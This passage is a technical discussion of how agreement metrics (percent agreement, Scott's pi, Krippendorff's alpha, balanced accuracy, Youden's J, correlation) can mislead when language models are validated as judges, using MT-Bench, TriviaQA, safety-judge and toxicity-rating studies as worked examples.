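MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer them. 58 people, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the answers in two ways. In pairwise comparison, it compared each pair of answers once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. In single-answer grading, it gave each answer a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the scores into comparisons.

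| | First question, ties counted | First question, ties left out | Follow-up, ties counted | Follow-up, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

Every agreement figure rises when ties are excluded, partly because two random labellers agree half the time when there are two possible verdicts and a third of the time when there are three. But the order also changes in three of the four comparisons, where GPT-4 is below the human figure with ties and above it without them. The largest swing is in single-answer grading of the follow-ups, where GPT-4 goes from eight points behind to two points ahead. With this many votes, the eight-point deficit probably isn't due to chance, but the two-point lead easily could be.

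On the first question, at least one side called a tie in about 42% of the comparisons between GPT-4's single-answer grading and a person, and in about 34% of those between two people. When one side called a tie, the other agreed only about a quarter of the time. Leaving out ties therefore removes mostly disagreements, and removes more of them for GPT-4 than for pairs of people, which helps to explain the change.

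The higher figure still has some merit, because single-answer grading picked the opposite winner from a person in about 9% of all comparisons, whereas two people did so in about 13%. GPT-4 therefore does well if a missed tie is a minor error, but badly if it is as serious as choosing the wrong answer.

Leaving out ties also makes judges that contradict themselves look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time and an early version of Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%, but GPT-4's was based on 63% of the votes and Claude's on only 48%, because verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties and left out.

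A judge that almost never calls a tie has the opposite problem. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only about 4% of comparisons. It picked the same winner as people 2,298 times, while a rival method that checks responses for key facts did so 1,862 times. But GPT-4.1 also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 times vs. 817), so its agreement was slightly lower than the rival's (67.6% vs. 69.5%) among comparisons where both the person and the method chose a winner.

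A third option is to count a tie as agreement with any verdict, though a judge that called every comparison a tie would then score 100%. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses this rule for two model judges that compared simulated interviews. In one set of comparisons, their agreement rises from 30.5% to 86.5%. The rule also changes which sets look most reliable, since one set rises from 40% to 91% and overtakes another that rises from 56.5% to 89%.

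### Agreement on items, scores and rankings

Thakur and colleagues had 13 judges mark nine models' answers to the same 400 questions as right or wrong, so ties could not arise. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers. Eleven of the judges were language models, and the other two were simple rules. "Exact match" accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, and "contains" accepts any answer that includes one.

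Almost all the judges had high percent agreement with people. Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. People marked about 70% of the answers correct, so a program that marked every answer correct would reach about 70% agreement.

The two metrics also rank some judges differently. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has higher percent agreement than exact match but the lowest pi of all 13 judges (0.26). Gemma would look excellent on average score alone, because it marked 72% of answers correct, close to the 70% that people marked correct. Exact match accepted only 41%. Gemma wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected many answers, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

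The next table shows three kinds of agreement for six of the judges. Pi measures agreement on single answers. The middle column, calculated from the printed scores, gives the range of percentage-point differences between the judge's score for a model and the human score. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's and the human rankings of the models.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Error in a model's score | Correlation of rankings |
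|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | +1 to +8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −4 to +3 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | −3 to +14 | 0.89 |
| Contains | 0.64 | −22 to −10 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | +6 to +26 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | −16 to +17 | 0.71 |

A judge's score for a model is off by the difference between the judge's false positives and false negatives, divided by the number of answers. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the score can be right even when many verdicts are wrong. The score's error cannot exceed the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree.

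This limit matters for one of the study's main warnings, that judges with more than 90% agreement can misstate a model's score by over 10 points. That can't happen on a single set of answers, where fewer than 10% of the verdicts would be wrong, but it can when the agreement figure is an average over several models. Llama-3.1 8B as a judge is probably an example, since its pi of 0.77 implies an average agreement of about 90%. Its scores were within five points of the human ones for eight models but 14 points too high for the ninth, the chat version of Llama-2 13B.

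Rankings tolerate a different kind of error. If a judge has the same recall and false positive rate for every model, then

measured score = false positive rate + J × true score,

where J is Youden's J. As long as J is positive, the model with the higher true score also gets the higher measured score, however far off both scores are. The "contains" rule comes close to this. It rejects correct answers that use a different wording from the references, so it gave every model a score at least 10 points too low. If it made no false positives, its recall would be between 0.70 and 0.82 for all nine models, which is steady enough to keep them almost in the human order.

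A judge can have a much lower pi than another and still rank these models about equally well. The correlations of 0.99 for string matching and 0.93 for Llama-3 70B are averages over random subsets of six models, and the difference between them does not show that string matching ranks models better. In the full list of nine, string matching swaps one pair of adjacent models and Llama-3 70B swaps two. One of Llama's swaps involves two models that people placed only two correct answers apart out of 400.

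A judge can also misrank models when their writing styles differ. The chat version of Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% under exact match, although people gave it 56.5%. Chat models tend to add words around the answer, so their output doesn't match the reference string even when the answer is right. Exact match had the lowest ranking correlation of the 13 judges, 0.67. Testing a crude judge on models with similar styles therefore doesn't show that it will rank a new, wordier model correctly.

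Thakur and colleagues also estimated how often each judge applied the marking criteria rather than guessing, using a formula that reduces to recall plus specificity minus one, which is J. Llama-2 70B scores higher than Mistral 7B on pi (0.69 vs. 0.66) but lower on J (0.66 vs. 0.70). Re-scoring can show that such reversals happen with real judges, but not which metric was right. The ranking results provide an outside check. Mistral 7B's rankings correlated more closely with the human ones (0.98 vs. 0.84), which favours J for someone who wants a ranking. This is only one pair, though, and Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B have different ranking correlations (0.94 and 0.86) despite having the same J (0.63).

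The choice between kappa and pi matters less in this experiment. An earlier version of the study used kappa and the current one uses pi, but an appendix still gives kappa's expected agreement in the formula for pi, so a reader who followed it would compute kappa. For Llama-3 8B, which marked 83% of answers correct, the two metrics would differ by about 0.01.

### Safety labels with one dominant answer

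Safety labels can be far more lopsided than trivia marks. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six model judges answered yes/no questions about two sets of chatbot responses, including whether each response was a refusal, was safe and gave an explanation. One set had 300 responses to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, and the other had 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows how much the judges agreed on the English responses.

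| Responses | Question | Percent agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Advice | Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| Advice | Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Advice | Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence | Refusal | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Violence | Safety | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The judges recognize refusals more reliably in the advice set than in the violence set when measured by percent agreement, but much less reliably when measured by alpha. Within the advice set, refusal also scores higher than explanation on percent agreement but lower on alpha.

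A reader can work out how rare refusals were in the advice set from the two figures for refusal. Observed disagreement is 0.23% and alpha is 0.40, so expected disagreement is about 0.38%. This implies that roughly 0.2% of the labels were "refusal", or three or four of the 1,800 verdicts. The same calculation for the violence set gives a split of about two to one between the labels.

This is another extreme case of the kappa paradox. The 99.8% is poor evidence that the judges can recognize refusals, because they saw so few. But the alpha of 0.40 depends on only three or four verdicts, and could change a lot if one of them were different. A larger sample of refusals would do more to settle the question than a different formula.

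The negative alpha for safety, by contrast, reflects real disagreement among the judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were much more lenient. Here the low alpha is a useful warning, and the 73.8% agreement understates the problem.

The study also tested whether each judge gave the same verdict when the same response appeared in English and in five translations. On the safety of the advice, Command-A, a model from Cohere, gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Haiku's verdicts matched 80.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Command-A is therefore the more consistent judge by percent agreement, but Haiku is more consistent by alpha. Command-A's figures imply that it gave about 99% of the responses the same label, which a judge could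 do while ignoring the responses. GPT-4o mini gave one label to every response in every language, so its alpha is undefined.

The paper concludes that raw agreement alone can greatly overstate how consistent judges are, and it recommends reporting both kinds of figure. The Command-A result supports that advice, as long as readers don't take the low alpha as proof of erratic judging. Neither figure measures whether the verdicts were correct, because the study had no human labels.

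### When the responses change

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges, all published systems for detecting harmful output, with people. It uses 6,642 human labels for responses that four open models gave to harmful requests, many of them in adversarial tests meant to get past a model's safety training. Such judges generally agree closely with people in their developers' tests, but on these responses they did little better than chance.

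The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and test. Accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, chance is 50%, and the low scores are not the result of a rare class. One judge scored 45% on responses from Llama-3.1 8B and 58% on responses from a larger Gemma model to the same kind of request.

A badly chosen threshold does not explain the results either. One of the judges, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 across the tests on Llama-3.1 8B, so no threshold could have made it accurate on these responses.

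Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not depend on the base rate, but this study shows that they can change substantially when the responses being judged change. A safety team that measured high balanced accuracy for a judge on ordinary responses could not assume the same accuracy on an adversarial test.

However, the researchers selected the responses in a way that made the task unusually hard. To save effort, they asked people to label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, the easiest responses to classify. People found only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper's text mistakenly attaches this percentage to the harmless ones). The results are therefore good evidence about responses that at least one judge misclassifies, or might misclassify. They do not show that the four judges would be near chance on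 everything a model writes in such a test.

The same labels show that judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. The researchers measured how close the four judges came to a unanimous verdict on each response and averaged this for each type of harmful request. For several types, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The alpha of 0.90 among model judges for refusals in the violence set could in principle hide the same problem.

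### Judges against a pooled label

Even with human labels, researchers have to decide what level of agreement counts as good, and they usually compare a model judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this comparison is often unfair to the people, because the judge is compared with a pooled label, such as the median of six ratings, while human raters are compared with other individual raters.

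Pooling removes noise, which makes the label easier to match. Suppose half the variance in each person's ratings comes from real differences in quality and half from independent noise. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50. The mean of six ratings contains only a sixth as much noise variance, so a judge exactly as noisy as one person would have a correlation with it of

1 / √(2 × 7/6) = 0.65.

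The judge seems to beat people by 0.15 although it is no better than any of them.

He and colleagues replace the human figure with a held-out-human baseline. They remove one rater and compare that rater with the median of the others' ratings. They repeat this for every rater, pool the pairs and compute a single alpha. In the example above, a person compared with the mean of the other five would also correlate at about 0.65, so the judge's apparent advantage would nearly vanish. A small difference would remain because the label used to score the judge pools one more rating.

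They applied the method to three existing datasets from software engineering, using the judge that each original study had found to be best. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of code for content, conciseness and fluency, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to their code) on how well they explained what had changed and why, and the judge was GPT-4. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and the judge was Mistral Large. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha for ordered ratings.

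| Ratings | People with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Summaries, content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summaries, content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

On the "why" ratings and on readability, the judge scores above the usual human figure but below the held-out person. The conclusion for these ratings therefore depends on which human baseline is used, even though the judge's verdicts and the formula for alpha stay the same. On the other ratings, including conciseness and fluency, the judge scores below both baselines.

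The new deficit for readability (0.12) is not statistically significant, and the one for "why" is only 0.03. He and colleagues also avoided pooling by treating the judge as one more rater and averaging its alpha with each person. The judge was behind in all nine comparisons, and only the 95% confidence interval for readability included zero. For "why", the gap was 0.04 (95% CI 0.01 to 0.07), so GPT-4 was very close to a typical rater on this question, but there is no good evidence that it was better.

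### Items on which people disagree

A single figure for a whole dataset also hides large differences between items. Half of the commit messages received "why" ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these contested messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while alpha among people was 0.40 and the held-out person reached 0.57. GPT-4's lead is 0.24 when compared with alpha among people but 0.06 when compared with the held-out person, and the smaller lead is not significant.

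Even the held-out baseline can be unfair to people here, because the same ratings decide which items count as contested. Suppose three people give a summary 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 matches the median, but two of the three people do much worse when held out. The one who gave 1 is compared with a median of 4, and the one who gave 5 with a median of 2. The summary counts as contested only because these people's ratings differed so much, and the judge's rating played no part in selecting it.

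He and colleagues had six raters, so they could separate the two steps. Three raters determined which commit messages were contested, and the other three provided both the pooled label and the human baseline. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the raters, GPT-4's lead on the "why" ratings was 0.03. Without this separation, GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters. Another check held out one rater and used the other five to select the messages and provide the label for scoring both GPT-4 and the held-out rater. GPT-4 was 0.04 behind in that check. The three differences fall on both sides of zero, and all are much smaller than the original 0.24.

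The code summaries had only three raters each, too few to divide in this way, so He and colleagues used a human-only control. They put one rater in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. If this rater also seems to beat the others, selecting the contested summaries is enough to produce such a lead.

The control reproduced the effect with a person in the judge's place. On summaries whose content ratings all differed, GPT-4 Turbo had led the held-out baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python. In the control, the person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. GPT-4 Turbo's lead, which had looked like superhuman judgment, was therefore smaller than an ordinary rater's when both were measured the same way.

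The control shows only that GPT-4 Turbo's lead is not evidence of better judgment. It does not prove that the model is worse than people on difficult summaries. The contested group in the original analysis was small, with 23 summaries in Java and 68 in Python, and the people may have had good reasons for their different ratings.

### Newer judges and a different metric

He and colleagues then scored Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same items, along with two methods that combine ratings from several agents. None of the five beat the original judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. On the "why" ratings, the three newer models had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with GPT-4's 0.75. These results are only limited evidence about the models' abilities, because the original studies had picked their judges as the best of several on these datasets, and He and colleagues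 reused those studies' prompts word for word.

Some of the lowest scores also come from skewed ratings, according to He and colleagues. On the 85 commit messages to which all six people gave the same "why" rating, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03. These messages were chosen because the people agreed perfectly on them, so a reader who saw only the people's alpha and the model's would think that the model had failed completely on the easiest items.

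To rank judges with a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which uses the average distance, in rating points, between the judge's rating and each person's. A score of 0 means the judge is no closer to people than a program that draws ratings at random according to their overall frequency, and 1 means it is as close as people are to one another. The metric gives the most weight to items on which people agree closely, and no weight to items on which they differ more than random ratings would.

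Human-Ceiling Agreement reverses one of the comparisons. On the conciseness of Java summaries, CodeVisionary, one of the two multi-agent methods, has a higher alpha than GPT-4 Turbo (0.53 vs. 0.45) but a much lower Human-Ceiling Agreement (0.05 vs. 0.29). The extra weight on uncontested items cannot fully explain this, because CodeVisionary also has the higher alpha on summaries that all three people rated the same (0.55 vs. 0.50). The two metrics also use different baselines. Alpha's expected disagreement includes the judge's own ratings, so a judge that spreads its ratings widely gets a more lenient baseline. Human-Ceiling Agreement takes its random baseline from the human ratings alone.

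## Simulations and case studies of choosing a judge

Re-scoring the same verdicts can show that two metrics give different judges the top score, but it seldom shows which judge is the better choice. To find that out, researchers have to test how well each judge does a job. Collot and colleagues simulated judges ranking chatbots by how often the chatbots break a rule. Guerdan and colleagues had language models decide which comments to filter out as toxic.

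### Why J matters for comparing models

Suppose a judge has a recall of R and a false positive rate of F, and a chatbot breaks the rule in a share p of its responses. The judge marks a share R of the violations and a share F of everything else, so

reported rate = R × p + F × (1 − p) = F + J × p,

where J = R − F. If R and F are the same for a second chatbot, F cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves the true difference multiplied by J.

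Collot and colleagues base their argument for J, and therefore for balanced accuracy, on this result. They compared two real judges. A true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.1 points with judge A (J = 0.61) and 4.9 points with judge B (J = 0.49).

But, as with the trivia judges, a judge with a positive J can shrink the difference between models and still rank them correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that when scores have only two levels, the ranking is preserved if the judge behaves the same way towards every model. Ranking errors then come from sampling noise, so the size of the reported difference matters only relative to that noise.

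The noise depends on how many responses the judge marks. If it marks a share q of n responses, the standard error of the reported rate is √[q(1 − q)/n]. For two chatbots with similar violation rates, the ratio of the difference to its noise equals the ratio for a perfect judge multiplied by

J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

This expression is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore needs four times as many responses as a perfect judge to detect the same small difference.

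J and correlation can rank judges differently, even in an example that Collot and colleagues use to argue for J. Of 1,000 responses, 200 are violations. A lenient judge flags 50 violations and 20 harmless responses, while a strict judge flags 40 violations and no harmless responses. The lenient judge has the higher J (0.225 vs. 0.200), so Collot and colleagues call it the better one, but the strict judge has the higher correlation (0.41 vs. 0.35). If two chatbots have violation rates of 18% and 22%, and each judge reads 1,000 responses from both, the strict judge will rank the chatbots correctly about 82% of the time and the lenient judge about 78%.

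### The judge-selection simulation

Collot and colleagues tested four metrics in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five chatbots. They drew every judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, and every chatbot's violation rate between 1% and 50%. Each judge labelled 200 responses from each chatbot. The best judge was the one that ordered the largest share of the ten pairs of chatbots correctly.

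The simulated judges also labelled a golden set of 800 responses, and the judge selected under each metric was the one with the highest score on that set. An appendix gives both sample sizes as 2,000 for the same table of results. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for violations and for harmless responses.

| Metric | Picks the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
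|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A random choice would find the best judge about a third of the time. The losses are small for all four metrics. Choosing by F1 loses almost one pair in ten, and choosing by balanced accuracy loses one pair in 30. The paper's text reports that accuracy and F1 produce 30–50% more ranking error than balanced accuracy, but its table shows twice as much for accuracy and nearly three times as much for F1.

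No metric could be expected to succeed every time, because the "best" judge is the one that did best on a particular random sample of responses. With only ten pairs to order, a slightly worse judge will often tie or win by luck.

When the share of violations in the golden set fell from 30–70% to 0.5–5%, accuracy's loss more than doubled and it became the worst of the four metrics, while balanced accuracy's loss rose only slightly. Enlarging the golden set improved results for every metric up to about 1,000 or 2,000 labels. After that, changing the metric improved the choice of judge more than adding labels did.

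Balanced accuracy had the smallest average loss at every base rate in the simulation, but the order of the other metrics was less stable. Although F1 is last in the table, it was usually only 2 to 5 points behind balanced accuracy at picking the best judge when Collot and colleagues varied the number of responses per chatbot. In the same test, accuracy was more than 10 points behind balanced accuracy at moderate and large sample sizes.

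### How realistic the simulated judges are

Drawing recall and the false positive rate from uniform distributions produces many judges that nobody would use. Half of the simulated judges have a false positive rate above their recall, so they tend to rank chatbots backwards. In one scenario out of eight, all three judges have this problem. Only about 7% of the simulated judges have a J as high as judge A's.

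These strange judges probably make F1 look worse than it would in practice. If 20% of a golden set are violations, a judge that marks 95% of responses as violations, regardless of content, has a J of zero and an F1 of 0.33. A cautious judge with a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 2% has a J of 0.18 but an F1 of 0.31. The useless judge has the higher F1, but a developer would notice that it marks nearly everything.

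Uniform draws also favour J as a selection rule. Two simulated judges differ in J by 0.47 on average, compared with 0.12 for judges A and B, and differences that large usually outweigh differences in noise. Many simulated judges also mark around half of all responses, where q(1 − q) barely changes. Real safety judges mark far fewer, so an extra false alarm adds proportionally more noise. At a violation rate of 1%, judge B would need about 10% fewer responses than judge A to detect the same small difference, even though its J is lower.

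The simulation by Collot and colleagues is good evidence that balanced accuracy is better than accuracy and F1 for choosing a judge to rank chatbots when the judges vary widely. It did not include correlation, so it does not show that balanced accuracy is better than correlation. A researcher can calculate the relevant correlation from each judge's recall and false positive rate, using the violation rate expected in the chatbots rather than the rate in the golden set.

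### Judges that make different errors on different models

The derivation also assumes that a judge has the same recall and false positive rate for every model it grades. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models, and that no choice of metric would then make the comparison reliable.

When violations are rare, a small change in a judge's false positive rate can reverse a ranking. If two chatbots had violation rates of 5% and 8%, judge A would report 17.6% and 19.4%. But if its false positive rate were 17% instead of 14.5% on the first chatbot, it would report 19.9% for that chatbot and wrongly rank it as worse.

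Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two model judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Correct answers count as positives. The last two columns give Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

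| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 |

Gemma 3 was better at biology, but both judges gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Choosing the judge by balanced accuracy would hardly have helped, because Gemma 4 has a higher J than Mistral Large on both models' answers, yet its estimate of the difference is almost as wrong. Favouritism does not explain the result, since Gemma 4 underestimated the accuracy of Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

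A researcher who measured J would have been warned by its low value on Gemma 3's biology answers, but the mathematics result is harder to foresee. In mathematics, J was moderate or high on both models, and the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero. Both judges still gave Qwen 2.5 a statistically significant lead when the two models were practically tied.

A judge can have the same J on two models' answers but different error rates. Suppose its recall is 0.9 and its false positive rate 0.3 on the first model's answers, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the second's. J is 0.6 in both cases, but if the models are equally accurate, the judge will score the first ten points higher because it is more lenient on that model's answers. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting recall, specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the compared models. Fiedler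 treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the comparison.

Correcting the scores afterwards can make the problem worse. Since the reported rate is F + J × p, a researcher who knows F and J can solve for p:

p = (reported rate − F) / J.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To use fewer human labels, a researcher might measure F and J on one model's answers and apply them to both models. Dividing the reported difference by J then gives the corrected difference, but it also magnifies any error in the reported one. In biology, this changed Mistral Large's difference from −12.7 points to −33.0. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse estimate than no correction.

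Measuring F and J separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but left a confidence interval of −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large. PPI++ did better. This method starts with an estimate from the human labels for each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine it, with less weight when J is low. It got the direction right with both judges, but estimated Gemma 3's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor at recognizing correct answers, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

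### Forced choice and response sets

In the examples so far, every response either was or was not a violation. Guerdan and colleagues study questions that can have more than one reasonable answer. For example, a comment might be toxic if meant seriously but harmless if it is a joke, and the rater may have no way to tell which it is.

In a forced-choice task, each rater must pick one option. In a response-set task, raters mark every option they consider reasonable, so a rater torn between "toxic" and "fine" can mark both. Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified if it offers fewer options than there are possible response sets. A yes/no question is underspecified because it has no option for "both". Adding "maybe" fixes this if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

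A judge can match people's forced choices perfectly while accepting different labels than they do, as in the earlier example of judges W and Z. This can happen when people who are torn tend to answer "fine" while models in the same position answer "toxic". Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the difference.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated the sets of options that people would accept, then created judges whose sets differed from the human ones by varying amounts. They also varied how people and judges picked one option when they accepted several. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions in these picks, the judge rankings from metrics that compare single labels, such as percent agreement and kappa, correlated only weakly with how well the judges did the job.

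Fully specifying the task also reduced the number of ratings needed. Judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as those chosen with three on an underspecified one. Human raters' mistakes mattered less in most simulations, even at an error rate of 30%, probably because they affected all the judges' scores in much the same way.

The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges picked by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. The first version, which had a different title, used five judges and one real task, and its abstract gave a figure of 34%. Neither figure shows how much worse a typical team's judge would perform.

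### The toxicity case study

The real task in the first version was to rate comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Guerdan and colleagues treated the comments as if a chatbot had written them. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. They used each metric to choose one of the five judges, then measured that judge's "decision consistency", the share of comments on which the judge and people made the same decision about whether to suppress the comment.

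Civil Comments contains only forced choices, so the probability that someone who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" is unknown. Guerdan and colleagues call this probability β and tried several values. The next table shows the judge selected using each metric and that judge's decision consistency. Coverage is the share of comments on which the judge's choice is among the options that people accept.

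| Metric | Choice if β = 0 | Consistency | Choice if β = 0.3 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (judge, human) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (human, judge) | Mistral Small | 6% | Mistral Small | 84% |
| Squared error on response sets | Mistral Small | 6% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% |
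| Coverage | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | GPT-4o mini | 64% |
| Best available judge | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61% | Mistral Small | 84% |

The 34% in the first version's abstract comes from the first row, where β is 0.3. A team that chooses by hit rate would select Claude Sonnet 3.5 and get a consistency of 55%, when Mistral Small would have given 84%. Some losses are larger. If β is 0.4, choosing by hit rate gives 42%, when Mistral Small would have given 100%. If β is zero, two of the metrics select Mistral Small, which gives 6% when another judge would have given 61%.

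The two rows for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence use the same data, but the divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions changes the selected judge from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Mistral Small. Readers of a paper that reports only "KL divergence" would not know which of these results to expect.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend metrics that compare whole distributions when only forced choices are available, but here those metrics can select either judge. Scoring by response sets can also lead to a poor choice. If β is zero, squared error on response sets selects Mistral Small, which then makes the same decision as people on only 6% of comments. This may be because squared error barely penalizes a judge for giving "toxic" a 55% chance when people give it 45%, although the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

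In the case study, Mistral Small's consistency with people's decisions rises from 6% when β is zero to 100% when β is 0.4. Its own decisions don't change, and a higher β can only move people's decisions from "allow" to "suppress". About 94% of the comments must therefore have moved, and Mistral Small must have suppressed all of them. A program that suppressed every comment would have done about as well as Mistral Small when β is 0.4. When β is zero, a program that suppressed nothing would have matched people on at least 94% of comments, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

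Decision consistency is a form of percent agreement, so these trivial programs score well on it, as they do on percent agreement elsewhere. The case study is good evidence that an unmeasured habit of the raters can determine which judge looks best, but much weaker evidence that Mistral Small was a good judge of toxicity.

The estimated rate of toxicity is just as sensitive, doubling when β rises from 0 to 0.05. For a comment to count as toxic, half of the raters have to choose "toxic" at β = 0, about 47% at 0.05, and only 29% at 0.3. Many comments must therefore lie just below the 50% cut-off.

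Guerdan and colleagues argue that a β of 0.3 or more is plausible because the two judges closest to people, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the dispute is over which judges are closest to people, and the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. Asking some of the human raters for response sets would give more direct evidence.

### Balanced accuracy and rare traits

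Balanced accuracy did best in the judge-selection simulation but failed the corrupted-label tests for neuron explanations. Both results are correct, because the simulation involves comparing rates while the tests involve identifying items.

The next table compares three labellers on a hypothetical set of a million items, of which 1,000 (0.1%) have some trait. The "difference kept" is J, the share of a true difference between two models that appears in the labeller's reports.

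| | Over-inclusive labeller | Strict labeller | Erratic labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Estimated rate | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Difference kept | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The over-inclusive labeller has an almost perfect balanced accuracy, although half of the items it marks do not have the trait and its estimated rate is double the true one. This overestimate may not matter when comparing two models. If a second model has a true rate of 0.2%, the labeller's estimate will be about 0.3%, so the difference of 0.1 percentage points is almost unchanged.

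The same labeller would work poorly as a neuron explanation, because half of the inputs that fit the description would not activate the unit. It would also work poorly as a monitor whose alarms people have to investigate. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 reveals this weakness.

Even for comparing models, the over-inclusive labeller's balanced accuracy of 0.9995 overstates its usefulness. The strict labeller halves every difference between models, but it also marks a quarter as many items, which reduces the noise. Both labellers have the same correlation with the true labels, so they need the same number of items to separate two models with rates close to 0.1%, about twice as many as a perfect labeller would need. The strict labeller also preserves ratios. If one model has the trait twice as often as another, the rates measured by the strict labeller will differ by a factor of two, and those measured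 by the over-inclusive labeller by a factor of 1.5.

The over-inclusive labeller is also more vulnerable to a change in false positives. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but if that rate doubled on one model's outputs, the reported rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the true difference in the example. Balanced accuracy would fall from 0.9995 to 0.9990.

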